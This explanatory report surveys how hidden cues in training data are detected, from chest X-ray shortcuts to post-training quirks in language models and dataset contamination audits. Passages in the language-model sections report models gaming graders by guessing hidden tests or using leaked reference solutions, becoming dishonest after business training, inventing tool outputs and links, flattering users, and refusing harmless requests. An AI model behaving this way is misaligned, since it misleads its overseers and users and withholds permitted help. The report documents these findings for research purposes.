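3. Run the network on a COVID-19 dataset believed to be free of the cue. It should not be able to separate infected from uninfected patients, so its AUC should be near 0.5.
4. Add the cue to one class of that dataset. The AUC should now be near 1.
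5. Use a network that passes both exams on datasets of unknown quality.

The table shows the AUCs of the detectives and of two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers, one trained on the public dataset COVIDx and the other on images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The Henry Ford images were also the supposedly clean dataset in steps 3 and 4.

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Classifier trained on COVIDx | Classifier trained on Henry Ford |
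|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The researchers found both cues in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three other datasets they checked, all curated by medical professionals. The classifiers' results are consistent with this finding. The one trained on COVIDx performed perfectly on images from that dataset and poorly on all others, while the Henry Ford classifier, which was less accurate on its own data, performed about equally well at every site.

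Zhang and colleagues don't report that the experts had looked for sharpness or contrast, so this result may not show that expert inspection worked. They do report that the infected and uninfected patients in the Henry Ford data came from the same hospitals over the same months, which prevents many cues at once, including ones that nobody can see. The boundary between clean and contaminated data is also a little vague, since the sharpness test scored 0.56 on Henry Ford and the dataset still passed.

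Each detective finds only the cue it was trained to detect, so someone has to suspect that cue first. Detectives can still be more sensitive than people. In a further test, the contrast detective almost perfectly separated real X-rays from synthetic ones that looked realistic.

### From detecting an attribute to using it

A network that can predict a patient's age or race from an image may still ignore that information when diagnosing a disease. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 networks to detect a disease and predict the patient's age at the same time, and varied how strongly the training encouraged or discouraged age information. The networks ended up containing very different amounts of it. They then tested whether the networks with more age information also had more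 unequal error rates between age groups. If so, the networks were probably using age as a shortcut.

For fluid around the lungs, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The researchers then removed some patients to widen the average age gap between ill and healthy people to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. In a version of the dataset balanced by age, there was no significant correlation. Among networks that contained similar amounts of age information, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life in those from the widened dataset and 1.6% in those from the balanced one. Knowing that a network can detect an attribute is therefore little help in predicting the harm it will do. Using the same method, the researchers did find that race acted as a shortcut in a model that detects enlarged hearts.

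In the acne dataset, age was apparently not the cause of the differences in performance, which reached 53% per decade, because changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. Anyone looking through the data would still have suspected age as a shortcut, since patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

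Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, tested whether diagnostic models use one disease as a cue for others, which is easy to overlook because the cue is itself a disease. Their program adds one condition to a real X-ray of a healthy person and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. All four models tested also changed their scores for conditions that the edit was not meant to add. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have partly learned to recognise sick people in general.

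Some of these changes may be correct, because the program often enlarged the heart without being told to. But an enlarged heart can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. A person viewing the training data would see nothing wrong, since sick patients tend to have several conditions at once.

### Scoring attributes before training

Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported in July 2026 that the work had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. G-AUDIT gives two scores to every attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the width of the picture.

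*Utility* measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. ICT Health describes skin images from two clinics, one of which saw many more cancer patients. Suppose the clinics supplied equal numbers of images, and 40% of one clinic's images and 10% of the other's showed cancer. Overall, 25% show cancer, so H(Y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the clinic lowers the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.09 bits. G-AUDIT then rescales the scores so that attributes with different numbers of categories can be compared.

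*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict an attribute, A, from the image. The tool trains a network on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and repeats this until every image has a prediction, Â. The score is the mutual information between A and Â. An attribute is a serious risk only if both scores are high, because a network must be able to detect a cue and benefit from using it.

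The second score can mislead because, if most cancer images come from one clinic, a network can guess the clinic by recognising cancer. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the work, by labelling images as having an artefact that did not exist. They assigned the label at random, but more often to malignant images, and networks "detected" the artefact well above chance. Measuring detectability separately among malignant and benign images removed the effect.

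They also tested real artefacts, including random noise that they weakened until people could no longer see it. The method detected 32 of the 36 combinations of artefact and bias strength. The four it missed all involved slight image compression, which had almost no effect on diagnostic models.

The table gives G-AUDIT's scores for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant from benign.

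| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of an image has no medical meaning, but it can reveal the camera or clinic. The networks could infer the original size even though they received every image at the same size, much as in the experiments on web photographs. To judge how much a utility of about 0.05 could harm performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with the same utility to the images, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and the disease. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and a correlation would rarely reverse completely in real hospitals.

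In HAM10000, another widely used set of skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source as the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink. They believe nobody had documented this before. Rulers and ink had attracted attention because people can see them in the images.

Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT would have found the chest drains and X-ray watermarks automatically. This seems too optimistic, because the tool scores only attributes that someone has recorded. ChestX-ray14 had no column for drains until a radiologist looked at the images and made one. Someone also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a legitimate sign of disease, as age may be.

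Running more detectors can produce more false alarms. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined over 20 methods in one program and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three raised an alarm every time, even when the data contained no cue. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five raised an alarm when the cue was weak, so the rule would have missed it.

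### Cues that nobody has found

The table lists how each cue came to light.

| Study | Cue | Could a person see it? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner | Chest drains | Yes, with training | Viewing images |
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital, partly through markers | The markers, yes | Testing at another hospital, then heatmaps |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Source of the X-rays, partly through markers | The markers, yes | Outside data and heatmaps |
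| Roberts and colleagues | Children as the comparison group | Yes | Knowing the data's origin |
| Winkler and colleagues | Ink on the skin | Yes | Knowing clinical practice, then a paired test |
| Gichoya and colleagues | Race | No | Training networks to predict it |
| Hill and colleagues | Probably clinic, equipment and background | Mostly no | Choosing an implausible target |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sharpness and contrast | Only by comparing many images | Purpose-built networks |
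| Pavlak and colleagues | Source of the skin images | Unclear | Scoring recorded attributes |
| Sourget and colleagues | Size of the optic disc | Yes, but it looks relevant | Altering the visible area |
| Bender and colleagues | Individual scanner | Partly, before correction | Examining the hardware, then training networks |

In most of these cases, a person could have seen at least part of the cue in the images, but looking at them was the first step in only one. The usual difficulty was recognising that an ordinary-looking feature mattered, which required knowledge of medicine or of where the data came from.

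These cases, like those found by automated auditors, can't be used to calculate a success rate, and the missing cues could bias the record in either direction. Cues that people can see and name are easier to find and explain, so the record probably understates how many are invisible. The unexplained signals at the edges of the chest X-rays suggest this. But a radiologist who notices a marker during routine checks and crops it out has no reason to write a paper, so successful manual inspection must be under-reported too. Most of the cases also come from public datasets that many outside teams have studied, and a hospital's private data may get far less scrutiny.

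One way to estimate how many cues remain undiscovered would be to have two teams audit the same dataset independently. If one team found 10 cues, the other found 8, and 4 were on both lists, the standard method ecologists use to count animals would give an estimated total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which 6 would still be unknown. This estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would tend to find the obvious cues.

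## Unintended patterns traced to the training data of language models

Few people outside a company can read the data that trains its language models, so outside teams can't audit it as they have audited public X-ray collections. Most discoveries instead begin when someone notices odd behaviour in a trained model and looks for the cause. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It could evidently add, but something in the form of the question made it contradict itself. When each of two similar questions was asked 20 times, it answered no to "Does 2+5=7?" every time but never answered no to "Can 2+5=7?"

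Murray and colleagues, who report this case, call the general problem *chunky post-training*. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples in a chunk demonstrate the behaviour but rarely show when it is inappropriate, so a model may learn to associate it with other features the chunk's prompts share.

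### Searching for odd behaviour

Their first tool, SURF, searches for prompts that make a model use a normal behaviour in the wrong place. It needs only the model's answers, and the user describes the failure in words, such as "contradicting a user who is right". The search then runs in rounds:

1. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them.
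2. The model under test answers about 360 such prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute a the weight w(a) = Σ sⱼ, which adds up the scores sⱼ of all the kept prompts that used it.
4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that cause trouble.

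Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and Tülu 3. Of the prompts it found for Tülu 3, 85% drew an unwarranted contradiction, 97% a needless refusal and 47% unnecessary code. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 9%, 1% and 32%. Because SURF searches for failures, these figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. When the researchers reworded the worst prompts in 20 ways, the average failure rate dropped only slightly and usually stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures didn't depend on exact wording.

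Most of these tests used a question with nothing before it. Adding the long instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude products made failures much rarer and harder to reproduce, so users of those products would probably see fewer failures.

### Tracing a behaviour to the data

The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, which is why Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3. To prepare, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the data and ten of every answer. A program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. Given a bad answer, TURF then takes four steps:

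1. *Identify what is wrong with the answer.* One judge model describes the answer without knowing the complaint, and a second picks the descriptions most responsible for it. A single judge tended to restate the complaint, for instance as "didn't follow instructions".
2. *Find similar answers in the training data.* The program retrieves the 1,000 closest answer descriptions.
3. *Count what their prompts have in common.* It tallies the clusters to which those prompts belong.
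4. *Match the trigger.* Among the attributes of the prompt that went wrong, the one with the highest count is the suspect.

In one case, Tülu 3 wrote code in reply to an ornately worded request about language. The suspected cue was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

### Whether a reader would have caught the patterns

The table lists patterns that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3. The last column is a judgement about what someone would notice if they read only the source that contains the pattern.

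| Pattern in the data | Behaviour of the trained model | What a reader of that source would see |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" are in one coding source | Answers formally worded requests with code | Coding questions, a few in stiff English |
| 220 rows say who made the model | Credits its maker with other companies' models | Correct answers |
| About 250 rows reject false inventions | Rejects true inventions too | Correct answers |
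| NuminaMath combines LaTeX prompts with answers that use a Python tool | Makes up the tool's output, especially when the question contains LaTeX | Answers that rely on a tool |
| Data-extraction tasks have set headings and one-word answers | Skips its reasoning when a question has the same layout | Suitably short answers |
| Some simple questions get a short story as an answer | Sometimes answers simple questions with fiction | Plainly bad answers |

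A reader would have caught the last pattern, answering a question with a story, from a single row of the training data. In one row, a parent asks how to give a child a passion for reading, and the answer begins "Title: Alex's Literary Adventure". The trained model produced such stories in about 8% of its answers to the researchers' example questions.

Manual inspection would have revealed only part of the problem in the mathematics source. About 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python module for algebra, so three random rows would almost certainly include one. A reader who knew that the finished assistant could not run Python should have objected. That reader would not have learned that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, because this requires a comparison with other mathematics sources, where LaTeX is very rare. Murray and colleagues showed the effect by adding LaTeX to questions from another dataset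 without changing their meaning. Use of sympy rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the results the assistant invented for the code were often wrong. The behaviour persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The invention rows would probably have passed inspection. In one, the question is when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't. Each such answer is correct, and the curators wanted a series of rejections because the source is meant to teach the model to push back. Yet the trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To foresee this, a reader would have had to notice that questions in the same form with a true premise were missing. Someone could read all 220 identity rows in a few minutes and find nothing to correct, but they have a similar gap.

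Layout is even easier to overlook. Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions with the headings of the data-extraction tasks, such as "Context:", without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, another company's model, barely changed, which suggests that Tülu 3's training data caused the change, not the difficulty of the new layout.

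Sometimes a keyword search is enough to find the training data behind an unintended pattern. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search of its training data for the phone's name found several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details about it. The search was easy because the model's behaviour had already shown which keyword to use.

### Testing cause and effect

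TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to test whether the rows caused the behaviour. They varied how many rows rejected false inventions and how many added rows accepted true ones. Models trained on fewer rejecting rows or more accepting rows were less likely to deny true inventions, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing CoCoNot, the source that contained the invention rows, also lowered the models' general tendency to contradict. The behaviour therefore came partly from the specific rows and partly from the material around them.

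They did the same with "I hope it is correct", a phrase Tülu 3 tends to end its mathematics solutions with. In the original data, the phrase appears in 93% of answers to mathematics problems set out in two numbered parts. Models trained without it never used it. Models trained on a mixture of data with and without the phrase used it at a rate that depended on the proportions, much as if they had learned its probability.

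These experiments are the best evidence that visible rows in a real dataset caused a particular quirk, but they cover only the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers. For other patterns, Murray and colleagues compared the released versions of Tülu 3 after each later stage. The patterns generally persisted, though some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no way to predict which would strengthen and which would weaken. Patterns also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

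### Why combining datasets creates new patterns

A pattern can exist in a combined dataset without existing in any of its parts, as the word "elucidate" shows. Within the coding source, formal and plain prompts both get code as an answer, so even a perfect audit of that source would find no correlation between formality and code.

The correlation appears when developers add the other sources. Assuming each use of "elucidate" is in a separate prompt, about 1.6% of the coding prompts contain the word, compared with about 0.04% of the rest. The coding source makes up 11% of Tülu 3, but 85% of the prompts with "elucidate" come from that source. The source is a confound, as the hospital was in the X-ray collections.

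The curator of the coding data could not have seen this without knowing how people word prompts in the other 18 sources. Changing the mixture can also create or remove such a pattern, even if no row changes. Only someone who examines the combined dataset can find these patterns, and Murray and colleagues point out that developers may never do so. A simple check would be to compare the wording and layout of prompts between sources and see whether those differences match differences in the answers.

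### The goblins in ChatGPT

Developers can trace a quirk further than outsiders, because they can also see the rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

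Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour outputs that mentioned the creatures.

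The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model learns the tic from the reward, repeats it in its outputs, and learns it again when developers reuse those outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

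There is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins. It is less certain that the reward also caused their spread to other answers, because the evidence is trends that rose together, not a comparison with a training run without the reward. Someone reading the example answers would probably not have caught the problem. OpenAI admits that a single goblin can be charming, and the problem came from a scoring rule, which doesn't appear in any row of the data. The investigators needed word counts, and they knew which words to count because people had noticed them in the model's answers.

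OpenAI also found the cause too late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which was already in training. The company had to instruct it in its Codex prompt to avoid goblins. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

A more serious side effect appeared in Claude Opus 4.7, whose training had included business skills and resistance to hostile agents. According to the next version's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a retail business, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour, but it was easier to scam, negotiated worse deals and was less successful.

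The account is brief, gives no figures and doesn't explain how the link was established. The two versions also differ in other ways, so comparing them is a less controlled test than the Tülu 3 experiments. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own training, and this company gave up a useful skill to remove the fault.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes the business data as looking like ordinary post-training data. If so, a reader would have seen lessons in bargaining and caution, and would have had to predict that they would make the model less honest. Researchers who attempted similar predictions from other datasets did only slightly better than chance. Even after a correct prediction, deciding whether to use the data would have been difficult, because the same training that taught the skill also made the model less honest.

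### Reviewing a model's behaviour during training

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also carried out what it calls a training data review. The name is a little misleading, because the material consisted of transcripts of the model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises and receives rewards. The review worked as follows:

1. The team sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training.
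2. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them in stages and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour.
3. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

The most notable finding was that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. At other times it worked out a scoring formula and aimed to satisfy that, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. In other transcripts, it recovered reference solutions that task designers had accidentally left in a project's version history. The reviewers saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

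A person who read 300 random transcripts would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing any of the speculation about graders, so the automated summaries made a real difference. The summaries may still have missed some cases, because a summary can leave out the detail that matters and a transcript shows only what the model writes down. When Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity, it found signs of similar unspoken reasoning in a small but non-negligible share of episodes.

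Reviewing transcripts in this way differs from reading examples before training. In reinforcement learning, developers supply tasks and a scoring rule, and the model produces the answers during training, so most of what it learns from does not exist in advance. Someone could still inspect the tasks beforehand, and might have found the leftover solutions that way. Transcript reviewers can see what the model did without having to predict it, but by then the model may have begun to learn the behaviour. They can also miss a side effect that appears only outside the training tasks, as when a model trained on insecure code gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

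### Preferences hidden in human votes

Developers also train models on preference data, in which a person or a model has compared two answers to the same prompt and chosen one. A row therefore teaches a difference, and a reader has to guess why one answer won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a program to find the reasons:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one list from the other.
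2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, so that each pair differs in about four of 32 features.
3. Have a language model describe each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong, then test the description on other pairs.
4. Estimate how each feature affects the vote with Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and α, β and γ are fitted to the votes. Including ℓ prevents a general preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for the feature.

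Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets of human preferences. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winner was often toxic. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, annotators preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, which annotators for other datasets marked down. The researchers warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

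Someone inspecting the data by hand would struggle to see even the strong bias against refusals on LMArena. About 16% of its pairs involve a refusal. If the refusing answer wins roughly 35% of those, a sample of 100 pairs would contain 10 or 11 refusals that lost and 5 or 6 that won. Each vote could be reasonable, since some refusals are unhelpful, and the split could easily be due to chance.

The features captured about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a model trained directly on the votes achieved. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The method finds correlations and can't prove that a feature swayed the voters, but a model can learn the feature whether or not it did.

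When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on a standard test rose by 37% with no loss of overall performance. The first three steps don't need any votes, so a developer can check how the candidate answers differ before paying people to compare them.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went further and tested whether such an analysis predicts what a model will learn. Their starting point is a standard result about training with a reward r. The ideal trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

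π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before training and β controls how far it may move. Any concept that tends to raise the reward becomes more likely, whether or not the developers intended to reward it. An auditor can therefore look for concepts that are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

Their program groups similar pairs and calculates, for each group and concept,

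Δ = (average of chosen minus rejected inside the group) − (the same average outside it).

Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of almost everything. One version of the analysis starts from concepts in the answers and looks for the parts of the dataset that favour them. The other starts from a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and looks for differences in the chosen answers there.

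Both versions of the method were tested on Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo models, by comparing a model's answers before and after preference training. The first version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed, and the second version's explained 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same features were used for both the predictions and the measurements, so these results don't show that the method would predict a side effect on an unrelated subject.

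In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, preference training on Dolci reduced refusals of harmful requests. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo and Tülu 3, describes the same problem in experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire, which traced part of the decline to preference pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. Some of these requests were framed as fiction or hypothetical scenarios. Goodfire has also studied a harmful behaviour that arose in an older Olmo model without being planted. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how suspicious they looked, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and retrained the model.

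Bhalla and colleagues started from prompts and found narrower patterns. Chosen answers flattered people who proposed speculative physics, and answers on sensitive topics included links that were almost always invented. The groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so a random sample would usually miss them. Anyone who opened one of the unsafe pairs or followed one of the links would see the fault at once. The researchers used a language model to name the groups and then read examples to check the names, so manual inspection worked well once a program had chosen the rows.

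The program had also flagged fan fiction with questionable content. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching preference pairs, but preference training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write such fiction. They then searched the data from the earlier stage of post-training and found a much larger group of similar examples, which may have taught the model to write it before preference training began.

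## Audits of large datasets for contamination, duplicates and wrong labels

A small random sample can show whether most of a dataset is usable, even when the dataset has a billion documents and nobody can read it all. The best evidence for this comes from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of five multilingual collections of web text. Each collection has a separate corpus for each language or language pair. A program usually identifies each text's language, so the language code is in effect a label and can be wrong.

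Fifty-one volunteers judged random samples of up to 100 lines from 205 of these corpora, about 21,000 lines in all. They marked whether each line was in the right language, in another language or not language at all. For corpora that paired sentences with translations, they also checked whether the translations matched.

Fewer than half the lines were correct in 87 samples, and none were correct in 15. Much of the text labelled Shona in the mC4 collection was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In a collection of translations from Wikipedia, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

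A random sample of each whole collection would have hidden most of these problems. About 63% of the lines in mC4 come from its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 93% of lines in mC4 were correct when they weighted languages by size, but 72% when they counted them equally. They therefore needed to sample each language separately, and the small sources in Tülu 3 would need the same treatment. A sample of 100 lines has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a corpus that is mostly junk.

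Volunteers often judged languages they did not speak, using dictionaries and web searches. For translations in the CCAligned collection, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. However, only 29% of CCAligned lines were correct on average, so someone who rejected every line would also have agreed fairly often. For a collection without translations, they agreed 98% of the time, even with finer categories.

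Reading a sample took under two minutes if it was clean English or obvious junk, and up to two hours of "detective work" if it was in an unfamiliar language. The whole audit therefore took between 7 and 410 hours.

Automatic language filters were a poor substitute for manual inspection. One widely used classifier had an average precision of 40.6% on the CCAligned lines. Filtering with a stronger one raised the median share of correct lines in the worst corpora from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. These classifiers are several years old, and newer ones may do better. The faults were also easy for the volunteers to find, because they were common and visible in a single line or pair.

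### Counting and searching web text

Other faults are visible only in totals. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, which contains 365 million English web documents. They counted words by website and found that the largest source was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations, some from badly scanned pages.

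Dodge and colleagues also examined the documents that C4's makers had filtered out. The filter removed every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. A program sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine or law. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The sample is small, but it shows that the filter was removing discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage, which no one could have seen by reading only the finished dataset.

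Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally loaded words in C4, the original training data of a question-answering model that tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A reader would have to tally nearly 600 such words for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The difference is a possible unintended cue, but Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown that it caused the model's bias.

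Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built general tools for this kind of work and applied them to ten collections. One tool counts things and the other searches for phrases. Simple counts exposed a lot of junk:

- *Document lengths* should form a smooth curve. In a collection called The Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut off a set of mathematics problems at that length.
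- *Repeated sequences* revealed badly cleaned pages. In C4, ten question marks in a row occurred 9 million times.
- *Exact duplicates* made up about half of the documents in RedPajama, a text collection, and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions.

Researchers still read samples by hand to check the programs' results. Elazar and colleagues used pattern-matching rules to search for phone numbers and other personal details, then examined 100 random matches for each kind of detail in each collection. In RedPajama, 94% of the supposed phone numbers were real, but in LAION-2B-en only 7% were, so the unchecked count for LAION-2B-en would have been far too high.

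### Near-duplicates and the CIFAR photographs

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a short code, or hash, from each document and looks for codes that occur twice. Changing one character changes the code, so this method misses near-duplicates. A common measure for those is the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of short word sequences in two documents. If two documents share 80 sequences and have 100 different ones between them, J is 0.8. Comparing every pair would take too long, so programs usually estimate J from a small set of hashes for each document.

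A program can find duplicate images by comparing the features that a neural network extracts from them. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) compared compressed features and found that roughly 700 million images, about a third of the collection, were duplicates.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, show how a person and a program can share such a search. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny photographs, each with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, which makes 500 million possible test–training pairs per set. Barz and Denzler reduced the work as follows:

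1. Train a small network on the training images and use it to turn every image into a list of features.
2. For each test image, find the training image with the closest features. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Sort the pairs from closest to furthest.
4. Have a person label each pair as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate, very similar or different, and stop after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports duplicates for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical pixels would have found nothing. Accepting every pair of images below some distance from each other would have caught most duplicates but also many false ones, so a person had to check the pairs.

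Their count is probably too low. Even if one in ten of the remaining pairs had been duplicates, there would have been a 12% chance of 20 pairs in a row being judged "different". They also mention another team's estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, more than twice their own.

The duplicates made the test easier. One network got 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images wrong but only 2.9% of those with duplicates. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by an average of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

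### Searching for test questions

The usual check for contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in a test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI's developers did this for GPT-3. They cut out any sequence of 13 words that also occurred in a test set, along with 200 characters around it. The method produces some false alarms, for example when a training document and a test passage quote the same line from a book.

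A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI discovered this only when it measured the overlap between its tests and its training data. Several tests overlapped almost completely, and the company left them out of the paper. Dodge and colleagues add that retraining the model would have cost too much.

A recent version of the method appears in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models. The developers' program works in four steps:

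1. Divide each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage.
2. Store every sequence of eight tokens from these parts in an index.
3. Look for the same sequences in each training document, and extend any match token by token to see how far it goes.
4. Score the overlap, and delete documents that score 0.85 or more.

A document that contains only the question scores lower than one that also has the answer. The developers looked at the results for each test and dataset before deciding what to remove, and found that contamination was rare. They also state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

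A search for runs of eight matching words misses a question if one word in every eight has been changed, even if the meaning is the same. A translation may share no words with the original at all. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of web text translated into 36 languages, therefore searches the English originals before translating them. It treats a matching sequence as contamination only if the sequence occurs fewer than ten times in the collection, presumably because a more frequent one is likely to be a stock phrase.

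### Contamination without shared wording

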